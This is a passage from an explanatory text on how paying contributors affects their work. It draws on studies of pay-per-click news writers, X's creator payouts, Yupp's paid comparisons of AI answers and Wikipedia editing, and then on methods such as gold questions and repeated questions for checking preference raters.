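Steemit has no comparison group to show how its authors would have written without audience pay. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) had one in *Incentivizing Engagement*, because they randomly assigned how freelance writers for a Kenyan news site were paid. The site normally paid 100 Kenyan shillings, about 96 cents, for each article it published. From September 2017 to the end of January 2018, 72 writers stayed on this piece rate and 74 moved to pay per click.

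An article on the new contract earned nothing if it got fewer than 400 views. Between 400 and 800 views, it earned 125 shillings per thousand, or 100 shillings at 800 views, the same as the old rate. After that it earned only 12 shillings per thousand, so an article with 5,000 views earned about 150 shillings. The firm set these rates so that average earnings would stay the same if people kept writing as before. Based on past figures, 27% of articles would have earned nothing and nearly 11% would have earned at least double.

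| Measure | Average on piece rate | Change with pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Earnings per writer per day | 62 shillings | −30 shillings |
| Time spent on an article | 31 minutes | +8 minutes |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles about national news | 38% | +19 points |
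| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The site got twice the traffic for less money, so the contract was a success in terms of advertising income. Writers also put more time into each article. But editors, who didn't know which contract a writer was on, saw no improvement in accuracy, depth, impartiality and style. The estimate makes a gain of more than about 0.12 points unlikely. The extra effort seems to have gone into attracting readers, much as higher prices on Google Answers may have bought longer answers but not better ones.

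The site's mission was to supply local news, but the click-paid writers shifted towards national politics. The figure for politics probably overstates this shift, because piece-rate writers wrote less about politics during the experiment. Editors often rejected duplicate stories, and the click-paid writers may have submitted theirs first. The period also included a disputed presidential election, when political stories were unusually popular.

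Balbuzanov and colleagues report that pay per click also made articles more toxic, meaning ruder or more hateful according to an automated classifier. This finding is less convincing. The average score rose by only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose just as much in a third group of 71 writers, who could choose their contract, though only 31% of them chose pay per click, so something else about the experiment may have caused the rise.

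Many writers cut back because the new pay was risky. Those who had described themselves as cautious published much less, while those who liked taking risks hardly changed. For writers, pay per click was partly a matter of luck, because they were very bad at predicting how many views an article would get. On the piece rate, their forecasts missed by more than 6,000 views on average, several times what an average article got.

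Letting writers choose how they were paid didn't solve this. Many who could have attracted big audiences stayed on the piece rate, and the group with a choice got no more daily views than the group without one. If raters are offered a choice between steady pay and a risky bonus, the best ones may not pick the bonus, because some of them may need to be sure they can pay the rent.

### X changes what counts as a view

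X began paying creators in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X is paying premium subscribers, but there is a catch* reported that Musk had announced in June of that year that creators would get a share of the money from ads in the replies to their posts, starting with $5 million. Only ads shown to verified users counted. Creators had to subscribe to X Premium, have at least 500 followers and have received 15 million views in three months. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* page later gave the minimum as 5 million views, and listed views by verified users among the factors affecting earnings.

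Counting only verified viewers made fake audiences more expensive, since each fake viewer would need a paid subscription. It did not stop people from attracting real viewers with other people's work. An account could copy a popular video and get paid for the views, while the person who filmed it might get nothing.

By April 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, was complaining that accounts flooding the site with "100 stolen reposts and clickbait everyday" had crowded out real creators, according to posts reproduced by Impress Watch. X called these accounts aggregators. It cut their payouts to 60% of the usual amount and promised a further 20% deduction in the next round. It also planned to pay less to people who put "BREAKING" on all their posts. According to Social Media Today, X was testing tools to identify a post's original author and send them part of the money.

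Four months later X decided to end the old program after September 7 (Moon 2026, *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*). The company explained that the program "had reached a point where its incentives were misaligned" (quoted in Scott, *X*).

The replacement pays only for original work, such as a creator's own reporting, photos, jokes or commentary. Copies and reposts "without meaningful transformation" earn nothing. A view counts if a Premium subscriber sees at least half of the post on their home timeline, according to Net Influencer. Repeat views by the same account, views of promoted posts and fraudulent views don't count. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* page says creators need at least 500,000 home-timeline views from verified users to join. Net Influencer gives the period as 90 days, which works out to about 5,600 views a day.

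Most of these changes make view counts harder to inflate, but the originality rule requires somebody to judge whether a post "transforms" its source. This adds a quality check to a scheme that was supposed to depend on audience numbers alone. Creators now have a reason to make the smallest change that passes, such as adding a sentence of commentary to someone else's video.

Under the new rule, views still don't measure accuracy, since an original rumor can attract as many subscribers as original reporting. In October 2023, Musk announced that posts would lose their revenue if Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had corrected them. That is closer to what someone paying raters needs, because the penalty depends on a check of the content. But a false post earns money until enough people notice the mistake and agree on a correction, and many false posts never get one.

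X's statements are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, not an independent measure of how its payments affected posts. Popular accounts copied other people's jokes long before the payments began. But X could see its payment records and had reason to defend its program, so its admission that the incentives were misaligned deserves some weight.

### Yupp paid the public to compare AI answers

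Yupp opened to the public in June 2025. Users typed a request, saw answers from two AI models side by side and chose the better one. They could also give reasons, such as clarity or accuracy. They then uncovered a digital scratch card to see how many credits their feedback had earned. Yupp sold the resulting data to AI companies and used it to rank models on a public leaderboard.

*This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, an article in Tom's Guide, described the rates. A thousand credits were worth $1, and most cards paid between 0 and 250 credits. Users needed at least 5,000 credits to withdraw anything, and could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour but estimated that regular users would earn between $1 and $5 an hour.

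Users also spent credits to ask questions, usually 50 for a text request and 100 for an image, according to *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's account of the site. If cards averaged 125 credits, a user would have earned a net 75 credits, or 7.5 cents, per text comparison and needed about 670 comparisons to reach the monthly cap. Some users could also earn 5,000 credits by inviting a friend who then tried the site and gave feedback. That equals the net earnings from about 67 comparisons, so a user who wanted money would have done better recruiting people than reading answers carefully.

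SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that Yupp intended to pay more for better feedback. Users probably could not have responded to this incentive, because payments varied too much. The Tom's Guide reporter found them so random that two equally useful pieces of feedback might earn very different amounts. Suppose careful feedback raised the average card from 110 credits to 140, a difference worth 3 cents, and individual cards varied evenly over a range of 250 credits. A user would need to uncover nearly a hundred cards, half after careful work and half after careless work, to be reasonably sure that care affected the payments.

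The reporter noticed that selecting more reasons seemed to earn more credits. Any users who believed this had an incentive to select extra reasons, true or not. Paying more for more reasons would repeat the mistake of paying planet-hunters on Mechanical Turk for each dip they marked. Random rewards may make the formula harder to game, but they also weaken the incentive to work harder, because users can't see what earns more.

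Withdrawal caps limited how much one account could make from careless clicking. They would have been less effective against someone with twenty accounts, who could in principle collect $1,000 a month unless Yupp linked the accounts. The minimum withdrawal and the cost of asking questions would have slowed that person down, but the scheme would still have been profitable. There is no public estimate of how much of this farming took place.

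Yupp had one advantage over ordinary preference rating, because its users could ask about things they needed to know. Somebody who wants a recipe for the vegetables in their fridge is a good judge of which answer helps. Paying for feedback weakened this advantage by giving people a reason to invent questions they didn't care about. Yupp also suggested prompts for users who had none.

### Why Yupp closed

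Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026, less than a year after launch. It had raised $33 million and signed up 1.3 million users, according to Failory's *Paid to use AI*, though YesPress puts the active community at about 90,000. Several AI labs were paying for its data.

Yupp founder Pankaj Gupta wrote that the company had not found a strong enough product-market fit, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations*. The founders also said that AI was moving from chatbots towards agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. Comparing two written answers is less useful when the customer wants to know which system can book a trip or repair a program without breaking something else.

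Failory adds that AI labs were spending their money elsewhere. Citing TechCrunch, it reports that labs increasingly relied on specialists, including people with doctorates, to judge models' work. Paying Yupp's casual users more would not have given them that expertise. In Failory's view, users also got tired of comparing answers and wanted one model that worked.

Neither explanation for Yupp's closure involves gaming. Yupp may have had a serious problem with careless or fraudulent ratings, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it caused the closure. The failure is therefore weak evidence on whether paying cash makes ratings worse. It is better evidence that a large supply of general opinions, even honest ones, may not be worth much to a developer who needs expert judgment.

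Some of Yupp's users would probably have compared answers without being paid. Chatbot Arena, a similar site that opened in 2023, collected millions of comparisons from people who got free use of the models but no money. Yupp also offered free use, which Gupta called "the point" in the closing announcement quoted by YesPress.

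## Recognition, volunteers and paid editing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors also work without pay from the foundation that runs the site, and they get the same benefits from it as readers do. Even so, volunteers had produced more than 35 million articles in over 280 languages by May 2015. Researchers have tested whether thanks and public credit make people contribute more. Businesses have also paid people to edit Wikipedia, sometimes secretly, which provides some evidence of how money affects a volunteer project.

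### How Wikipedia checks unpaid work

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the site keeps every earlier version. If an edit makes an article worse, another editor can revert it to the previous version in a few seconds. Each article also has a talk page where editors argue about wording and sources. Volunteers who check for bad edits can't study every change, so they rely on signals such as a user's experience and reputation, according to *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020). On the German-language Wikipedia, a newcomer's edit stays hidden from the public until an established editor approves it.

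These checks discourage beginners. Gallus (2017) notes in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* that newcomers are more likely to be warned than welcomed, and that reverts make them much less willing to continue.

Wikipedia's quality depends on volunteers' goodwill and on their correcting one another. A preference label usually comes from one rater, and nobody revises it afterwards. An AI developer who found equally devoted volunteers would still need a way to catch their mistakes.

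### Barnstars for busy editors

Wikipedia editors thank one another with barnstars, small pictures of a star that anyone can post on another editor's page with a note. A barnstar gives the recipient no money or extra powers.

Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave out barnstars at random. They started with the most active 1% of the 144,120 people who had recently edited the English Wikipedia, excluding administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They drew 200 editors from the rest, gave barnstars to 100 of them and followed both groups for 90 days.

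Both groups edited at a slower rate than before, as one would expect of people chosen for being unusually busy, but recipients slowed down less. The median recipient made about 1.9 times as many article edits in those 90 days as in the 30 days before, compared with 1.2 times for the median editor who got nothing, a difference of 60%. Five recipients stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 people in the other group.

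Twelve recipients later got another barnstar from somebody else, compared with two people in the control group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients, so Restivo and van de Rijt think the first award raised their standing. If so, barnstars don't reliably show who does the best work.

The experiment measured the number of edits but not their quality. The count is also a rough measure of quantity because, as Gallus points out, one person may write a whole article and save it once, while another saves after every small correction.

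### An award for newcomers

Barnstars might not work on new editors. Restivo and van de Rijt's *No praise without effort* (2014) warned that rewards could be counterproductive for editors not yet part of the core community. Gallus tested this on the German Wikipedia with an award called the Edelweiss with Star.

Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, a computer script listed everyone who had just made their first edit to an article. Gallus removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, and kept only people with at least one edit that was still visible. That left roughly 370 newcomers a month, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received the award. It appeared on their talk page and on an official list, under the names of respected Wikipedia editors. The announcement gave the number of possible candidates, over 4,000, but left out that the winners were chosen at random.

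| Still active | With the award (1,617 people) | Without it (2,390 people) |
|---|---|---|
| In the first month, any activity | 42% | 35% |
| In the first month, editing articles | 36% | 32% |
| In the first month, on talk pages | 19% | 13% |
| In the first quarter | 52% | 47% |
| In the second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| In the third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| In the fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter | 21% | 20% (difference not significant) |

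Some of the extra activity in the first month was people saying thank you. Leaving out edits to the award's page and to the recipients' own pages cuts the gap from seven points to five. Gallus had to give about 25 awards to keep one more person editing articles in the first month, which is a good return because an award costs almost nothing.

Gallus considers several explanations, including status, a sense of belonging and learning that somebody had noticed the work. Only 5.8% of recipients moved the award to their personal page, where it was more prominent, so showing off was probably not the main reason. Several wrote back that they were happy to have their contributions recognized, and one said the award had prompted them to start their first article. Another assumed the award was for a particular article and thanked a mentor for helping with it.

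Like Jiang's random upvotes on Stack Overflow, these awards kept people contributing, but nobody measured whether their work improved. A data vendor could use a similar award to retain trained raters, but it would first have to check that they were worth keeping. The award would soon lose its meaning if every rater got one.

### What made economists comment

Many Wikipedia articles need an expert more than another enthusiast. Yan Chen, who had also led the pricing experiment on Google Answers, and a new team studied what would persuade academic economists to help. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and their 2020 draft of the same title gives more detail on the design.

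Between May and December 2016, the researchers emailed 3,974 economists and asked each to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on a few articles. The email had six versions. All said that an average article got 426 views a month, and half added that the chosen articles had each received over 1,000. A third of the economists read nothing about personal benefits, a third read that the articles might cite their research, and a third read the same and were also promised a public acknowledgment.

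Of those who opened the plainest version of the email, 45% agreed to help. Mentioning citations raised this to 51%. Promising more readers or public credit made no difference to the response rate, according to the University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024).

The effect of mentioning citations is uncertain. In the draft, it was clear only in emails that also promised popular articles, and even there it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The researchers wrote their analysis plan, *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2018), more than a year after the experiment ended, so it offers less protection than usual against picking favorable results. It is also unclear what the economists were responding to. "These articles might cite you"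 promises a private benefit, which is the interpretation in the draft, but it also tells economists that the articles are in their field, which is the interpretation in the published version.

Of the 1,603 economists who agreed to comment on Wikipedia articles, only 512 commented on at least one. None of the six emails had a significant effect on what people actually contributed. By December 2019, Wikipedia's editors had worked 114 of the 1,097 posted comments into articles.

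The economists wrote longer and better comments when the article was close to their own research. Chen and colleagues measured closeness with cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists of word counts, it is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Suppose an economist's abstract uses "auction" three times and "bid" once. An article that uses each word twice has a similarity score of 0.89, while one that uses "auction" once and "tax" three times scores 0.3. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with comments about 18% longer. Student judges also gave comments from closer matches higher marks for quality.

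The researchers did not assign close matches at random, so the economists who got them may have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, since someone who knows a subject needs less time to spot errors. It suggests that a data vendor should send answers about auctions to an auction theorist before it tries more elaborate bonus schemes. In Edelman's data from Google Answers, answerers who stayed within a few subjects also got better ratings.

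### Payers with something to protect

In June 2015, the New York Times reported that the public relations firm Sunshine Sachs had been editing its celebrity clients' Wikipedia articles. Its edits to the article on the model Naomi Campbell, for example, removed a mention of the poor reception of her 1994 album. The firm admitted that some employees had not disclosed that they were working for clients.

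After a cut like this, the paragraph still reads well and a fact-checker would find no errors in it, but readers come away with a better opinion of the client than the full record supports.

Since June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. The foundation adopted the rule after volunteers traced hundreds of accounts to Wiki-PR, a company that sold Wikipedia articles to businesses. The English Wikipedia also strongly discourages paid editors from changing their clients' articles directly and asks them to propose changes on the talk page instead. But disclosure invites closer checking, so clients with more to hide have a stronger reason to pay for secret edits.

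A similar bias can enter preference data if the payer or the rater has an interest in which model wins. Raters hired to compare a company's model with a competitor's may guess which result the company wants. Hiding which model wrote each answer protects against this better than asking raters to declare their interests, but it fails if they can recognize a model by its style.

### A paid translation drive

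Google caused a different problem around 2009 and 2010, when it paid for translations of English Wikipedia articles into Tamil and several other languages. At Wikimania 2010, the annual conference of Wikipedia editors, the Tamil editor A. Ravishankar said many of the Tamil articles were stiff, literal translations full of links to pages that did not exist. He said some were about American entertainers of little interest to Tamil readers, because Google had used search data to choose the topics.

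No one meant to mislead anyone, but the translators' job was only to put text online, on topics someone else had chosen. Volunteers complained that the translators did not respond to comments or fix mistakes, so volunteers had to make the corrections themselves. People who start Wikipedia articles usually expect other editors to challenge them, and many stay to improve what they wrote. The translation drive paid for first drafts but did not include the discussion and revision that make them acceptable.

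### The crowding-out argument

Besides attracting people with other motives, payment may weaken the motives of people who would have done good work anyway, an effect known as crowding out.

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood discouraged people from giving it and made the supply less safe, because sellers had a reason to hide illnesses. He compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood. The two countries had different health systems, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of payment.

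Gneezy and Rustichini ran an experiment for *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Israeli students received a fixed sum for answering 50 questions from an IQ test, and some were also paid for each correct answer:

| Extra pay for each correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23 |
| 1 shekel | 35 |
| 3 shekels | 34 |

Students did worse with a tiny bonus than with none, but a decent bonus improved their results. One explanation is that students without a bonus simply tried to do well, while those offered a tiny one considered whether each answer was worth the effort. The 3-cent and 5-cent bonuses on Mechanical Turk also failed to help, though they don't seem to have done any harm.

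In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole offer another explanation, based on reputation. In their model, a person who contributes an amount $a$ at a pay rate $y$ gets

$$(v_a + v_y\,y)\,a - C(a) + x\left(\gamma_a\,E[v_a\mid a,y] - \gamma_y\,E[v_y\mid a,y]\right)$$

Here $v_a$ is how much the person cares about the cause, $v_y$ is how much they care about money, and $C(a)$ is how burdensome the effort is. The last part is their reputation, which rises if they seem generous and falls if they seem greedy, and $x$ measures how many people are watching. Higher pay makes the first part larger but can shrink the last, because onlookers can no longer tell whether a contributor is generous or just wants the money.

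If nobody is watching, $x$ is zero and payment can only encourage people. This form of crowding out is a reasonable worry for Wikipedia, where every edit is public and editors know one another by user name. It should hardly affect a preference rater whose labels go into a private dataset.

### Does crowding out apply to AI data?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that workers on data platforms start out with some interest in the tasks, but that payment gradually wears it away. In their account, platforms respond by paying more and controlling workers more tightly. Workers then concentrate on finishing quickly, for instance by asking a chatbot to do the task. Santy and colleagues recommend designing tasks that people would want to do anyway, such as games, and using outside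 rewards sparingly.

One of their main pieces of evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got nothing. Afterwards, the children who had been promised a reward chose to draw less than the others, and the pictures they had drawn for the reward were slightly worse. The surprise reward did no such harm. This fits the results with barnstars and the Edelweiss award, which nobody was working to earn.

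But the children already enjoyed the activity before they were rewarded, whereas many preference raters took the job because they need the income. Few people compare two chatbot answers about tax law for fun. The children also lost interest after the rewards stopped, but raters normally stop working when their pay ends, and developers don't expect them to continue. Successful volunteer sites don't show that removing pay would improve the data either, because Wikipedia's editors choose their own topics and correct one another's work, while a developer also needs somebody to judge the dull comparisons.

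Paid raters may still have some motivation that a badly designed bonus could damage. Suppose a rater's pride in the work makes checking a doubtful claim worth 20 cents to them. A 3-cent bonus for each check might turn this into a commercial decision and cut the value of pride to 10 cents, leaving the rater with 13 cents' worth of reasons to check instead of 20. A 50-cent bonus would more than make up for the loss. Tight monitoring could do similar damage by making careful raters feel distrusted. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much pride preference raters take in their work or how easily they lose it.

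### Paid and unpaid contributors on the same site

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compared volunteers and paid workers on Drafty, a public spreadsheet about computer science professors that anyone can edit. For six weeks in spring 2023, the researchers checked edits by ordinary visitors and by people hired through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each of the 115 paid workers had to add a missing professor from a particular university. The job was supposed to take 15 minutes and paid $2, $3 or $4, equivalent to $8, $12 or $16 an hour.

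| Information | Unpaid edits that were correct | Paid edits that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's name | 98% | 94% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Year of joining the university | 94% | 50% |
| Research field | 96% | 63% |
| Where they got their bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |
| Where they got their doctorate | 98% | 79% |
| All edits, including new and deleted rows | 96% | 76% |

This large gap doesn't show that payment made anyone careless. Visitors could fix whatever they knew, while paid workers had to fill in a whole row about a stranger. Visitors who took a survey also rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 for the paid workers. Some of the paid workers' mistakes, such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning, came from not knowing the field. Others look more like low effort, such as copying the wrong year from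 a professor's web page. A few workers submitted professors who did not exist.

Higher pay did not detectably improve accuracy, which was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16. The differences were not statistically significant, and roughly 110 edits at each rate were too few to reliably detect a gain or loss of several points. Pay did not depend on accuracy, so the result agrees with Mason and Watts's finding that a higher rate alone doesn't improve the quality of work.

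The survey, which 121 people completed properly, also asked them to choose between imaginary tasks. The paid workers cared most about pay, while the volunteers cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical or helpful. In both groups, people whose edits had all been correct cared less about pay and more about the task itself. Both groups disliked the idea of earning points or badges.

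Wallace and colleagues found that 31% of workers paid $8 an hour mentioned interest or helping others as reasons for doing paid tasks, compared with 7% of those paid $16. Higher pay may have crowded out these motives, but the workers had seen the rate before accepting the job, so the higher rates may instead have attracted people who cared more about money. Half of those paid $16 said such work helped to pay their bills, compared with 18% of those paid $8.

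To find out whether payment changes the people who receive it, researchers would have to pay randomly chosen volunteers for edits they were already making. A data vendor could run a similar test by giving a random half of its raters a small accuracy bonus for a month and then withdrawing it. If their work then became worse than the other half's and stayed worse, that would be good evidence of crowding out. A brief dip would be harder to interpret, because the raters might just be annoyed about losing money.

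## Checking raters with gold questions, repeated questions and audits

A data vendor has to measure accuracy before it can pay a bonus for it. It can plant comparisons with known answers, ask raters the same question twice, or have someone review part of their work. Each method gives a noisy score. The noisier the score, the more the vendor has to check and the more a rater's pay depends on luck.

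### What twenty gold questions can detect

A gold question is a comparison whose answer the payer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. How much the payer learns about a rater from it depends on how clear the answer is.

Take a rater with η = 0.8 in Liu and colleagues' model, who judges four comparisons out of five carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a pair where 95% of careful raters would choose answer A, this rater chooses A with probability 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%, compared with 95% for someone who is always careful. On a pair where 70% would choose A, the figures are 66% and 70%. If $p$ is the share of careful raters who would choose A, the gap between the two raters is

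$$(1-\eta)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so it shrinks to nothing as opinion approaches an even split.

Suppose the payer gives each rater 20 gold questions and sets a pass mark:

| Share of careful raters who choose the gold answer | Pass mark | Always careful: chance of passing | Careful 80% of the time: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 of 20 | 98% | 35% |
| 95% | 18 of 20 | 92% | 46% |
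| 70% | 13 of 20 | 77% | 64% |

With the 95% questions, the test fails about 8% of careful raters and still passes nearly half of those who are careless one time in five. With the 70% questions it is almost useless, and the payer would need roughly 300 of them to separate the two groups as well as 20 of the 95% questions do. Someone who answers by coin flip has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 18 right. So twenty good gold questions will catch people who aren't trying, but won't reliably catch the occasionally careless.

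A payer can also estimate η from the score. If a rater gets 17 out of 20 on the 95% questions, the best estimate is (2 × 0.85 − 1)/(2 × 0.95 − 1), or 78%. The standard error is about 18 points, so the rater could easily be careful on nearly all items or on only 60% of them.

### Certain answers that look ordinary

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* draws two requirements from this kind of model. The first is that gold questions should have near-certain answers. As an unsuitable example, the paper gives a question about the history of the bed with two long, similar answers, both running from prehistoric mats to adjustable mattresses. A rater who disagrees with the answer key on that pair may just have a different opinion.

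Second, gold questions should look like the rest of the work. If raters can spot them, their scores on those questions don't measure the quality of the labels the payer will use. The paper recommends a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can work together to identify a small set that keeps coming up.

These requirements partly conflict, because when nearly everyone prefers one answer, the other is often so bad that a rater can reject it at a glance. In the paper's second version of the rater model, careless raters respond less sharply to differences in quality instead of flipping coins. A rater at 0.8 behaves as if the gap between the two answers' scores were 80% of its true size. On pairs where 95% of careful raters agree, this rater gets 91% right. On pairs where 99.99% agree, they get more than 99.9% right, so catching them would take an impractical number of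 such questions.

Gold questions with near-certain answers can catch raters who don't read, but may miss those who read too fast to notice subtle errors. The best gold questions are probably hard to answer at a glance but have answers that are certain once someone has checked. An example is a pair of responses in which the more fluent one gives the wrong date for a law.

To find gold questions cheaply, the researchers suggest using a reward model. If $\hat p$ is the model's predicted probability that people will prefer the first answer, the payer keeps the pairs with the highest certainty,

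$$2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

and has experts remove any bad ones. The researchers tried this on six datasets. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the reward model agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. That still leaves room for some wrong answers in the key, so the experts' review matters. The method also favors questions that an AI model finds easy, so a rater who pastes every pair into a chatbot would probably pass.

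### A trial with ninety raters

The same researchers tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person did nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers to a risky request. Two of the nine were gold questions. Each person earned £1, plus a 50p bonus for getting both gold questions right. The researchers warned them in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

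Forty-five raters got two gold questions on which a reward model's preference was more than 99.99% certain. In one, someone bitter about a breakup asks how to use social media to make their ex feel bad. One answer advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, while the other recommends posting hurtful comments. The other 45 raters saw the same two questions, each with an added sentence saying it was an attention check and which response to select. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could use them to measure accuracy.

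| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven: raters who got both gold questions right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by only four points, and each person answered only seven of the questions that measured accuracy. If about a quarter of the raters in each group failed, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

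The instructed questions may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. In the version the paper prints, the sentence added to the breakup question tells raters to select the hurtful answer, although their job was to choose the safer one. Some careful raters may have failed this check because they followed the main instructions, which would have raised the average accuracy of those who failed.

The researchers suggest that real gold questions have more influence on how raters behave. The experiment can't show this, or that gold questions make raters more accurate, because everyone had the same bonus and there was no group without one. It does show that gold questions can help a payer identify accurate raters. Two gold questions are far fewer than the researchers recommend. Under the coin-flip model, a rater who always guesses has a 25% chance of passing both, and a rater who is careful 80%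 of the time has an 81% chance.

### Checking against an expert

A payer can also check ordinary work, by asking an expert to judge some of it again. Liu and colleagues set out the usual procedure:

1. The payer picks some of the rater's comparisons at random.
2. An expert judges each of them independently.
3. The payer counts how often the two labels agree.
4. If the share is below a threshold, the payer concludes that the rater was not careful enough.

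Experts have opinions too. If $p$ is the chance that a careful rater would choose A and $p_e$ is the chance that an expert would, the rater and the expert agree with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both chances are 95%, $c$ is 0.81. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 82.4% of the time. If both chances are 70%, $c$ is 0.16 and those rates fall to 58% and 56.4%. An expert check is weaker than a gold question on the same pair because the expert might hold the unusual view.

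Liu and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of checks any method would need, even if the checker knew exactly how the population would split on every pair. For three of the four preference datasets they studied, reducing the risk of misjudging a rater to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 checks. The fourth needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week and the payer wants to assess the rater weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of those comparisons. The payer might as well hire experts to do the labeling, but their work would also need checking.

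This is a strong argument against judging raters every week, but a weaker one against expert checks. A payer who adds up the results over several months can manage with a couple of dozen checks a week, but will react more slowly when a rater stops trying.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves instead. In a self-consistency check, the payer picks some of a rater's comparisons at random, puts them back in the queue and counts how often the second label matches the first. In their model, the two labels match with probability

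$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ/2 is the chance that even a careful rater contradicts themselves. If that chance is 2%, an always-careful rater gives matching labels 98% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 does so 88% of the time. It doesn't matter how divided other people are. Repeats also need no expert, although the payer has to buy a second label for each repeated pair.

Under the formula, a pair of labels has the same chance of a lapse in attention as a single label, and one lapse leaves the pair with a 50% chance of matching. If a rater's attention lapses separately on each viewing, the rater is careful both times only 64% of the time when η = 0.8. The match rate then falls to about 81%, so the check works better than the formula predicts.

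A self-consistency check needs fewer samples than an expert check whenever 1 − δ is larger than the average value of $c$. The table gives rough numbers of checks for telling an always-careful rater from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 10% risk of misjudging either:

| Check | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Gold questions on which 95% of careful raters agree | 65 |
| Gold questions on which 70% agree | 890 |
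| Expert, on pairs where 95% of raters and experts agree | 110 |
| Expert, on pairs where 70% agree | 6,300 |
| Repeats, if careful raters match themselves 98% of the time | 40 |
| Repeats, if careful raters match themselves 68% of the time | 1,100 |

Repeated questions are the best method in the table if careful raters rarely change their minds. Liu and colleagues consider that a natural assumption. Their main calculations set δ at 0.02, and they tried values up to 0.20, which means a careful rater contradicts themselves at most 10% of the time.

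The 68% in the last row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people recruited through Prolific compared two AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers left the slight preferences out when testing their model because they found them too unreliable.

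Ten people is a small group, and switching to "about the same" apparently counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer. Some of the ten may also have been careless, and a match rate can't distinguish a careful rater with unstable opinions from a careless one with firm opinions, because the formula contains only the product of η and 1 − δ. Still, 68% is well below the 90% or more that Liu and colleagues assumed.

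A rater whose choices are unstable may still have a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is still worth recording. If the two choices were independent, that person would give the same answer twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A payer who docks pay for every mismatch would punish such a rater for answering a close question honestly. The penalty also discourages raters from correcting a mistake they notice the second time. The payer could instead count only repeats on which the rater first expressed a strong preference, though raters who know this may stop expressing strong preferences.

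Raters are more consistent on some kinds of question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. They agreed with one another much less, scoring 0.37 for overall similarity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated questions are most useful in cases like this, where each rater's views are steady but differ from those of other raters.

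### How a rater could fake consistency

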